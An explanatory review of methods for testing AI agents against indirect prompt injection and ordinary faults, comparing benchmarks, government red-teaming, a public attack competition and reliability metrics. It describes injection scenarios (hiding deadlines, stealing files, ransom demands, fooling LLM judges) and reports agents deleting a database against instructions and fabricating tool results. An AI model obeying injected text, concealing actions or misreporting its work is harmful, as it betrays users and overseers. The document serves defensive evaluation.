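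An injection can also make an agent look worse than it is by making the user's task impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has replaced the bill's contents, so no agent could pay it. A harmless-text version inserted in the same way would expose this fault, because the agent would fail there too.

The attacker's check needs testing as well. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) found a plausible legitimate reason for every injection task in AgentDojo. A user might ask an agent to change the recipient of a recurring payment after the rent moves to a new management company. In an attack, the same action is wrong only because the attacker asked for it. The harness can count the action as an attack only if the user's own task would never produce it, so the tester should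 run the attacker's check on the clean and harmless versions too. In the runs by Shahriyar and colleagues, neither version ever met the check.

### The government versions

*AgentDojo-Inspect* is a fork (a separately maintained copy) of AgentDojo by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. The institute added a bridge to run AgentDojo's tests in the Inspect software, fixed bugs, and removed some poor tasks. It also added injection tasks in which the attacker tries to steal data in bulk, and a command-line environment to test whether an attacker can get the agent to run malicious code. The original AgentDojo has since incorporated most of the bug fixes and all of the new data-theft tasks.

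Inspect also has its own version of *AgentDojo*, from UK AISI, which includes the American command-line tasks. One setting turns off the injections, so a tester can run the same user tasks without them. This version comes with one built-in attack. American and British government testers have developed stronger attacks but have not published them.

UK AISI compared results from its Inspect version with the original leaderboard for two older models. GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks without an attack in both, but its attack success rate was 48% on the leaderboard and 31% in Inspect. Some of the gap may come from the tasks, since the Inspect version uses the later task set, which has more injection tasks in the office setting. A company that switches between the two versions should measure its model again before concluding that the model has become safer.

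### 2,500 cases from 500 prompts

AgentDojo was designed as a security benchmark. The method in *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (Ganiuly and Smaiyl, 2025) is closer to reliability testing, because it starts with ordinary prompts and perturbs them. Ganiuly and Smaiyl collected 100 clean prompts for each of five tasks: answering questions, summarising, translating, reasoning and writing code. They made four altered versions of each prompt, for a total of 2,500 cases including the originals. They ran each case three times on four models, all now superseded.

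The study altered prompts in four ways: adding a direct instruction to do something else, hiding instructions in quoted material, adding irrelevant or misleading text, and subtly rewording the prompt so that its intent changed. Only the first two are clearly injections. The irrelevant text could have served as a control, but the study counts it as an attack. The subtle rewording may change the right answer, so a model that responds differently may be correct.

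Ganiuly and Smaiyl scored how far performance fell, how safe the outputs were, and how similar each output was to the clean prompt's output. None of these scores measures whether the model did the injected task. A model that translated a sentence and then obeyed the injection could score about the same as one that translated it and added its own comment.

The combined score also has an arithmetical problem. The published formula makes it a weighted average of three parts, but GPT-4's combined score of 0.871 is lower than all three of its parts (0.883, 0.932 and 0.884), which is impossible for a weighted average. The other three models' scores have the same problem. The ranking of the models, with GPT-4 first, still holds on each part separately. The study is mainly useful to testers for its method of building many cases from a small set of clean prompts. The same prompts would make a sound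 test if the irrelevant text were used as a control and a check were added for each injected task.

### Singapore's starter kit

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) combines injection tests and ordinary reliability tests in one programme. These voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, set out five risks to test before a company releases an application: factual errors, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. IMDA's definition of robustness covers both spelling errors and adversarial phrasing, whereas Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from theirs.

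For indirect injection, IMDA advises the tester to list the outside sources that the application reads, plant instructions in a few of them, and then make ordinary requests that lead the application to read those sources. The tester checks whether the application treats the planted text as data or follows it as instructions. IMDA suggests measuring the attack success rate and how well the application does its intended task with and without an attack. The result without an attack helps separate security failures from general weakness. The suggested measures don't include a control with harmless planted text, so a company that followed them exactly could mistake distraction by the added text for injection.

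IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, so the 200 emails would be enough by that standard. It also warns that its guidance on indirect injection does not replace proper cybersecurity testing.

One of its case studies is CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks possible scams and false claims on WhatsApp. Advai, a British testing company, tested it with 300 samples from one public benchmark and 100 from another, then with 386 prompts that people had written for the service. The public benchmarks gave a quick first view, but the testers needed the custom prompts to find weaknesses particular to CheckMate. They scored the results with simple classifiers, a judge and human reviewers.

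### When the judge reads the injection

A model judge that reads the transcript of an injection test also reads the injected text and may be influenced by it, a problem that does not arise with typos. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use model judges in AgentDojo because an attack that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge. The scores would then be least reliable when the attack was most effective. Using RAND's harness to have a judge grade agent transcripts would carry the same risk.

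Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested how easily text can sway an LLM judge. Their tool, RobustJudge, starts with a deliberately poor answer, changes it using one of 15 attacks, and has a judge either score it or compare it with a good answer. On translation tasks, the strongest attack raised the score in about 95% of cases. In comparisons, judges failed to prefer the good answer about 51% of the time.

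The 95% counts any rise in score, however small, after correcting for changes in the answer's quality. By this measure, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 83% of cases, but they moved its scores by only about 0.12 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. No type of judge resisted every attack, and the wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference. One attack succeeded against the small model Mistral-7B in 38% of comparisons with one set of instructions and 96% with another. The defence that stopped the most attacks also ruined the judge's scoring of honest answers.

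The rates don't carry over directly, because those attacks were written for the judge and an injection probe is written for the agent. But text that isn't addressed to a judge can still mislead it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote agents' stated reasoning without changing their actions, which raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90% across 800 runs on web tasks. A hijacked agent that explained the tag as part of its job might get past a judge in the same way.

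Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, separates attacks that give the judge a direct command from those that sway it through content. He found that a committee of different models resists attacks better than a single judge. Replacing one small model with a committee of seven cut the attack success rate from 74% to 19%. But a judge that attackers can still fool 19% of the time is poorly suited to measuring a 12% attack success rate.

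Checking the final state avoids the problem. A program that looks in the database for the order number and the tag does not interpret the email, so instructions in the email cannot influence the check. *INFUSE* (2026) extends this to agents that work through a command line, where the program looks for signs such as network requests to the attacker or changes to protected files.

However, a state check detects only the outcomes the tester specified. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that strict pass-or-fail checks miss partial attacks and so understate the attack success rate. For example, one AgentDojo injection task succeeds only if the travel agent both books the most expensive hotel in Paris and emails the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did only one of the two, and the benchmark recorded a success rate of zero, even though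 the email alone would leak the user's data. Checking each harmful step separately fixes this. *Render Before Reading* (2026) takes a related approach and reports both a strict and a relaxed success rate.

Results that exist only as text, such as a summary slanted by the injection, may need a judge. *LivePI* (2026) gives its judge the transcript and the evidence from automatic checks, and tells it not to count an attack as successful merely because the injected text appears in the transcript. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, recommends comparing how often a judge flags faulty runs with how often it flags the clean runs they came from. In his test, four kinds of hidden fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the request and the reply could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of runs with these faults, and would have flagged the clean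 runs just as often. When he told the same model to check each step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

A judge therefore needs to see the steps, which include the injected text. The tester can reduce the risk that this text influences the judge by replacing it with a neutral placeholder before the judge reads the transcript, since the harness has a record of exactly what it inserted and where. Some risk remains because the agent may have repeated the instruction in its own messages.

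## The view that robustness is part of reliability

American regulators require more than good average performance before they approve a flight computer. They aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and they require sensor tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University want developers to hold AI agents to a similar kind of standard. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control judge their systems, and found the same four demands in each field. A system should behave the same way every time, keep working when conditions vary, fail in ways that people can foresee, and do limited harm when it fails.

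This view concerns ordinary variation, such as a customer typing carelessly, a database starting to return its fields in a different order, or a server timing out. Any company that deploys an agent should expect all of these, even without an attacker.

### What one accuracy figure hides

Suppose two agents each handle 60% of refund requests correctly. One always succeeds on the same 60 of 100 kinds of request, and the other has a 60% chance of success on every request. The company can identify the 40 kinds that the first agent gets wrong and send them to staff. It can't do this with the second agent, which might grant a customer's request on Monday and refuse the same request on Tuesday.

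Rabanser and colleagues use a comparison like this to answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept that an agent that is always right is also consistent. But agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. How much the difference matters also depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reads its output, but unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself.

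Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), written by four people who worked on the framework and a colleague, makes the argument to CAISI. It argues that unreliable behaviour is a security threat even without an attacker, since an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts is enforcing the company's policy at random. It also cites New York City's official chatbot, which gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. Critical infrastructure is expected to require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. To show even 99.9% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, far more than most agent benchmarks provide.

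The usual way to expose an inconsistent agent is to measure pass^k, the probability that it succeeds on all of k runs of the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this metric with a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent serves that customer using a set of tools and a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct state. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

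Newer models still show a wide gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time. *E-Bench* (2026) ran agents three times on tasks set in real software products. Kimi-K3, the best of them, succeeded in 73.79% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 87.62% of the tasks but all three times on only 58.82%, so its results varied between runs on nearly three tasks in ten. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have succeeded all three times on only about 40% of them. The actual figure is higher because Kimi-K3 solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and a company could learn which tasks it solves reliably.

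### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The Princeton framework turns the four demands into scores between 0 and 1. For consistency, the tester runs each task several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent that approves three refunds in five scores 0.04. Other consistency metrics compare which actions the agent took, in what order, and at what cost.

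An early version of the outcome formula scored a task 0 unless every run had the same outcome. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the researchers corrected this after four readers noticed it. Even the corrected score depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would score about 0.04 with a very large number of runs but about 0.23 on average with five, because a few runs often agree by luck.

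The formula for robustness to rewording is a capped ratio:

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

Acc_0 is the agent's accuracy with the original instructions, and Acc_para is its accuracy with paraphrases. If the company's model handles 90% of requests in their original wording and 86% after rewording, it scores 0.86/0.90, or about 0.96. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better on the paraphrases. Two more ratios replace Acc_para with accuracy under injected faults and accuracy in a changed environment. The agent's overall robustness is the average of the three ratios.

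Predictability measures how well the agent's confidence predicts its errors. After each task the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100, and the tester compares the ratings with the results. For safety, GPT-4o searches the transcripts for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check, and grades them by severity. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave safety out, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average score.

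The Princeton group does not present its scores as reliability in the classical sense, which is the probability of running for a stated period without failure. Measuring that would require an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and the group argues that none of these yet exists for an agent that may encounter any web page or request. Pan and colleagues think a reliability claim means little without all three. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different uses. The Princeton scores can rank agents on a benchmark, while a company that wants to know its chance of going a month without a wrong refund must first define its own failures and conditions.

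### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and the 165 questions of GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The τ-bench airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

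Each agent ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. On τ-bench, the simulated customer also kept to this style in later messages.
- A fault injector gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, mostly through time-outs, server errors and rate limits (refusals because of too many requests).
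- The environment presented the same information differently. An airline tool that used to return a departure time of "14:00:00" now returned "2:00 PM", under a field with a slightly different name.

According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness and the other scored 0.62, so faults had little effect on most of them. Prompt robustness varied much more, from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82. The most accurate agent solved 79.2% of the questions and scored 0.88 for prompt robustness, which implies that it solved about 70% of the reworded questions. With 165 questions, a drop that large is probably not due to chance.

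Rabanser and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive because agents seemed to handle server failures but struggle with casually worded questions. On τ-bench, however, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when requests were reworded. The researchers suggest that the airline tools allow only a few ways to act on a request, so a slight misreading does limited harm. A GAIA agent that misreads a question may start a different web search and never recover. If this explanation is right, prompt robustness depends on both the model and the task, and the company would have to measure it on its own customer requests.

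Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. They also review several public failures, including a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and conclude that tests like theirs could have revealed each weakness before release. Testing whether an agent still obeys "do not delete the database" when the instruction is reworded is a sensible precaution, but they reached their conclusion by matching each incident to a metric after the fact.

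### What the ratio leaves out

A ratio measures the share of its own accuracy that an agent loses, but the company may care more about how many customers it loses. The least accurate agent on GAIA solved 12.9% of the questions and had the lowest prompt score, 0.66, but it lost only about 4 percentage points. The most accurate agent had a much better score, 0.88, and lost more than 9 points.

Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.5* pages both report a perfect 1.000 for prompt and fault robustness on τ-bench, but Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, had an accuracy of 20.5%, while GPT-5.5 had 79.5%. The scores can match because Rabanser and colleagues designed the robustness metrics to be independent of capability, so they should be read alongside accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku's scores are also based on fewer successes. Both models' accuracy and consistency figures match what three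 runs of the 26 tasks would produce, so the stated five runs may be wrong for them. If there were three runs, Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 16 of 78 attempts, and a ratio based on so few successes can change a lot by chance.

Like any comparison of averages, the ratio also misses changes that cancel out, which the flip rate would catch. The cap causes a smaller problem in the opposite direction. Even when rewording makes no real difference, chance puts accuracy slightly below the original about half the time and slightly above it the other half. The formula counts the drops but caps the ratio at 1 when accuracy rises, so even a perfectly robust model would average slightly under 1.

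Two details of the design affect how to read the GAIA scores. First, one of the sample paraphrases mentions Paris in a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, which saves the agent a step. A paraphrase that makes a question easier hides some of the harm that rewording does. Second, the environment test on GAIA changes the question as well as the tools, by putting it in lower case, changing the date format and adding "please" and "thank you". Every agent still scored at least 0.91 on that test, so lower case and polite filler seem to matter little, and the larger losses on paraphrases probably come from changes to the words and sentences themselves.

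### A surface instead of a score

The Princeton tests apply rewording and faults separately, but a real customer can phrase a request unusually while the booking system is down. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) measures the two together, along with repeated runs. It defines R(k, ε, λ) as the average over tasks of the probability that an agent succeeds on all k runs when the tester perturbs the instruction at level ε and injects faults at level λ. R(1, 0, 0) is ordinary accuracy. R(2, 0.2, 0.2) is the chance of succeeding twice in a row with perturbed instructions and unreliable tools. The values of R over all three variables form what Gupta calls a reliability surface.

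Gupta's agents work in a simulated calendar, travel agency, support desk and online shop. A program checks the final state to determine whether the agent succeeded. For example, when the task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, the program checks for a confirmed booking in Bob's name on the cheaper of two flights. The tester can then reword the instruction and apply the same check. The agent can search in a different order or phrase its reply differently, as long as it books the right flight. Gupta calls this an action metamorphic relation because it links a change in the instruction to the expected final state instead of the expected text.

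The idea suits the company well, since "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should leave the same record in its database. But the check must also catch unwanted changes. Gupta's sample check covers only the expected booking, so an agent that also booked Bob on the more expensive flight would pass. Comparing the final database with a complete goal state, as τ-bench does, would catch the extra booking. An injection test needs this stricter comparison because an attacker usually wants the agent to take an extra action.

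Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original instructions and 88.1% at ε = 0.2, while GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95% to 88.75%. These results are plausible but rest on little data. Gemini's percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes out of 160 runs, a difference of 14 runs. Those 160 runs covered only 20 tasks. At each perturbation level, each task ran eight times, twice with each of two agent designs, both with and without injected faults. Two tasks failing every time under perturbation could account for the drop, so the percentages can't show whether rewording weakened the agents in general or made only a couple of tasks fail.

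The cause of the failures is also unclear. At ε = 0.1, Gupta replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the instructions. At ε = 0.2, he added paraphrases, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, such as a customer asking for nine o'clock and then changing it to ten. He attributes the drop to brittleness to paraphrasing, but any of the three additions could have produced it. A correction tests whether the agent can update a plan, which is a different skill from understanding a synonym. The paper's own definitions do not include paraphrases and corrections until ε = 0.3. Because a single ε value can cover several kinds of change, a tester who wants to fix the problem would do better to report results for each kind separately.

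The comparison of fault types has the same weakness. Gupta ran 80 trials with each type and concluded that rate limits do the most harm. The agents succeeded in 75 trials with rate limits, 77 with a mixture of faults and 79 with time-outs, so rate limits and the mixture differ by two trials.

He acknowledges that the study needs more models, more repeats and a larger scale. Both models are now old, he ran each configuration twice, and the surface has six measured points for each combination of model and agent design. The framework is more useful than the measurements. A company could test several hundred of its own requests on the same grid to see whether its agent still works when odd wording and faulty tools occur together.

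### Faults between the agent and its tools

Netflix engineers routinely broke parts of their live service on purpose to see whether the rest would keep running, a method known as chaos engineering. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo applies this method to agents by placing a thin layer of software between the model and each of its tools. When the agent calls a tool, the layer can pass the call through, refuse it, delay it, leave it unanswered or change the reply. Neither the agent's code nor the tool's code has to change, so a tester can add the layer to an agent that is already in use.

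Iannillo tried five faults on three models (GPT-4, a smaller relative and o3, all long superseded). The five tasks were simple, such as splitting a restaurant bill with a tip. Each fault lasted for the whole run, and each run had 60 seconds to finish. The 225 runs divide as follows:

| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer, no warning | Timed out | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
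| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No reply | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Garbled reply | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong reply | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

Slow replies did no harm, and the agents usually rejected garbled ones. But a slightly wrong reply, for example from a calculator, led to a confident wrong answer in more than half of the runs. Iannillo describes the three models as equally vulnerable to this fault, but by his counts o3 gave a wrong answer in 4 of 15 runs, GPT-4 in 9, and the smaller model in 11.

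He attributes o3's overall lead to its ability to do simple sums without a tool. When a tool never responded, the agent succeeded only in runs where it did not call that tool. Those runs don't measure recovery from a fault, just as a prompt injection test doesn't measure resistance if the agent never opened the email.

The Princeton fault scores may be high for a related reason. In the published pseudocode, the fault injector retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent therefore meets a fault on 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would have about a 19% chance of seeing at least one. Nine in ten faults also come with an explicit error, and none is a plausible wrong value. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, scores near 1 mostly show that agents do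 well when their tools seldom fail.

Agents do much worse when the faults reach them. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) put nine types of fault into 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and each task had another route to the answer. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases. In 6% to 26% of the faulted runs, they confidently reported a specific result they had never obtained. The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. These results come from different tasks than the Princeton ones, but they cast doubt on the idea that fault robustness in general is close to its ceiling.

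Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, distinguishes noticing a fault from recovering from it. He ran six models as agents on 24 multi-step tasks, injecting one fault into some runs and none into others. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how often they noticed the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault. Some of those reports were justified, since the simulated tools produce errors of their own. Instructing the agents in the prompt to check each result made no difference.

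Kraishan scored recovery by whether a run with a fault ended in the same state as the same model's run without one. Two fault-free runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time, so he used that figure as the baseline. When a tool disappeared, agreement fell to 39.9%. The effects of time-outs, renamed parameters and wrong values were too small to distinguish from run-to-run noise. Without the fault-free comparison, the faults would have appeared to cause much of the disagreement. The method is still limited, because a noisy baseline can hide a real effect and an agent may reach an acceptable state that differs from its earlier one.

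### From corrupted replies to malicious ones

Rabanser and colleagues do not test deliberate attacks, but they note in their research agenda that prompt injection affects all four of their dimensions. Pan and colleagues list poisoned documents alongside ordinary tool failures. Tests for faults and attacks can use mostly the same software. For example, the layer that corrupts a tool's reply can also insert an injection probe and record whether the agent received it.

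The fault test needs little change to cover some attacks. An attacker with access to a supplier's invoice might change the account number without adding any instruction. The agent then receives a well-formed, plausible but wrong value, much as it did in the ChaosLLM runs, and pays the wrong person unless it checks the value. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to error messages more than to the content a tool returns. An attacker who hides an instruction in a tool's reply also benefits from the agent's trust in that content. But neither Kraishan nor Iannillo tested whether the agents that miss wrong values are also the ones that follow injected instructions.

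An agent that receives a suspicious number should check it or tell the user, but an agent that reads a stranger's instruction should normally ignore it and finish the user's task. Retrying is a good response to a time-out because the server may have recovered, but an agent that fetches a poisoned page again will read the same instruction.

Failure rates from accidental errors also do not apply to attacks. Suppose one tool reply in 1,000 is slightly wrong by accident and the agent passes on about half of these errors, roughly as in Iannillo's runs. About one reply in 2,000 then causes a wrong answer. An attacker who controls the reply can make it wrong every time, so about half of the replies would cause a wrong answer, even if the attacker never learned which false values work best.

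## The view that injection must be tested by an adapting attacker

An attacker whose hidden instruction fails can reword it and try again, whereas typos and server failures don't adapt to the system. Security evaluators therefore want injection tests to use adaptive attacks, which the tester revises in response to the system under test.

### Passing a list

Suppose the company wants to lower the 12% attack success rate it measured on 200 emails. An engineer adds a filter that rejects any email containing the exact sentence used in the probe. When the company reruns the 200 emails, the attack success rate is zero. But an attacker who asks for the tag in different words gets through as often as before. Testing 2,000 emails wouldn't reveal this, because they would all contain the same sentence.

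Few developers would write such a crude filter, but training can have a similar effect. Public lists of injections mostly contain texts that worked on older models, and a developer can train a new model to resist them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should be held to the standard used in cryptography, where evaluators assume the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences, the majority of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) achieved an average success rate of about 92% against defences for web agents.

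### From 11% to 81%

CAISI demonstrated the problem in January 2025 with an experiment on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released three months earlier. It was among the best models at resisting the standard attacks in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, and it resisted them much better than the previous version had. A company that relied on those attacks to test its agent would have thought the upgrade made it much safer.

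CAISI and UK AISI then held a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They developed new attacks against the model using a random selection of user tasks from the simulated office, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, whereas the strongest standard attack had succeeded 11% of the time.

The attackers set some tasks aside to guard against finding wording that worked only in the cases they had practised on. The new attacks, which the team had developed for the simulated office, also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and Slack account, so a real attacker may not need to know much about a company's setup. Reporting the best of several attacks can slightly exaggerate its strength, because it may have come out ahead partly by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 percentage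 points.

The model is long superseded, so the 81% doesn't apply to current models, but a company can copy the procedure. For an adaptive test, the harness has to return each result to the person or program writing the injections, so that they can revise the text and run it again. The company could let its attackers practise on 100 of its 200 emails, then run the finished attacks once on the other 100. Only that last run should count. The report should also state how many attempts the attackers had and what they could see, because a 12% success rate after an afternoon's work is more worrying than the same rate after a month.

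### One attempt or twenty-five

An attacker can also succeed by repeating the same attack, since a model's output varies from run to run. Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the attacker's counterpart to pass^k, since the model has to resist every attempt. If the company's probe had a 12% chance of working on each email, an attacker who sent five emails would have a 47% chance of at least one success, and one who sent 25 would have a 96% chance.

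CAISI made 25 attempts at each of five injection tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. This is a large increase, but much smaller than the formula would give if p were 0.57 for every task. The chance of all 25 attempts failing would then be about 1 in 1.5 billion, so the average would have been nearly 100%.

The observed average was lower because success rates differed greatly between tasks. For example, if an attack works 71.25% of the time on four tasks and never on a fifth, the average for one attempt is 57%. After 25 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the four tasks but not on the fifth, so the average is 80%. CAISI's actual rates may have been different, but if each task had a fixed success rate and the attempts were independent, at least one task must have had a rate of about 6% or less per attempt.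 Otherwise, the average after 25 attempts would have been above 80%.

The tasks also differed in how much harm they would do:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger a two-factor authentication code, which helps protect an account if someone steals the password
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
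- emailing the user's five largest files to the attacker, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom

The attack that ran a malicious program often succeeded, and it could let an attacker take over the user's computer. File theft seldom worked but would be very damaging. The 57% average doesn't show either fact, so CAISI recommends looking at the results for each task as well as the average. A single figure for k attempts should be the average of each task's rate over k attempts. Putting the average p into the formula instead overstates the risk, as it does here.

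The right number of attempts depends on how much effort and risk each one involves for the attacker. Sending another email takes almost no effort, although 25 strange emails from one address might attract attention. An instruction on a public web page gets a new attempt every time someone's agent reads the page.

Repeating an attack may achieve less than adapting it, however. The company's probe succeeded on 24 emails, and it may always work on those and never on the other 176. In that case, repeating the probe would leave the success rate at 12%, but a reworded probe might work on many of the 176. A tester who reports a success rate "within 25 attempts" should therefore say whether the attacker could change the text between attempts.

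### A public competition

CAISI and UK AISI relied on their own red-teamers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the AI security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

Each participant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A marketing email contains injected instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

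Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

The 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 counts every attempt, including beginners' first drafts, and a few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results, so the rate does not measure how often a skilled attacker would succeed. In about 12,000 attempts, participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

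The requirement to hide the action also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply met the other conditions in only about half of those cases. A company loses money when its model pays a false refund, even if the model mentions the payment afterwards, so it should record the action and the concealment separately.

In other ways, the competition made attacks easier than usual. Participants could see the conversation before the agent read their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on the agents' single-turn vulnerability. That is reasonable given how much the attackers knew, but a more skilled group with the same knowledge could have found stronger attacks, and the competition can't rule that out.

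After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester using a fixed list of those Qwen attacks would have measured a success rate of zero for Opus 4.5, although participants had beaten it in more than a third of the scenarios. This is strong evidence for the security evaluators' view, because the attacks on the Qwen list were written by people who were trying to win.

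### Figures for newer models

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, where the tests allowed up to 200 attempts.

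Gray Swan also publishes independent results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on Gray Swan's injection test in December 2026, with Anthropic's models close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst.

| Model | Source | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | iAfrica | 15 | 2.3% |
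| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | iAfrica | 15 | 94.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer through its screen, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | VentureBeat | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | VentureBeat | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | VentureBeat | 200 | 0% |

The figures come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank models across sources, but it does show how much the number of attempts and the type of work matter. For the same Claude model, a company could quote 0%, 17.8% or 78.6%, and all three would be correct. As in CAISI's study, the rise from 17.8% to 78.6% is far smaller than the formula would give if every scenario were equally easy to attack.

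OpenAI's 8.5% comes from a fixed test, even though the test allows 15 attempts. It uses 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions in the first months of 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so people had adapted those attacks to earlier models. The fall from 27.0% is good evidence that Astra resists known attacks better than its predecessor, but attackers who had practised on Astra might have succeeded much more often.

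OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. But OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra too, so part of this improvement may be specific to the kind of attack GPT-Red writes. A test with an attacker kept out of training would be more convincing. OpenAI used such an attacker to write half of the prompts in its fixed tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give help it should refuse.

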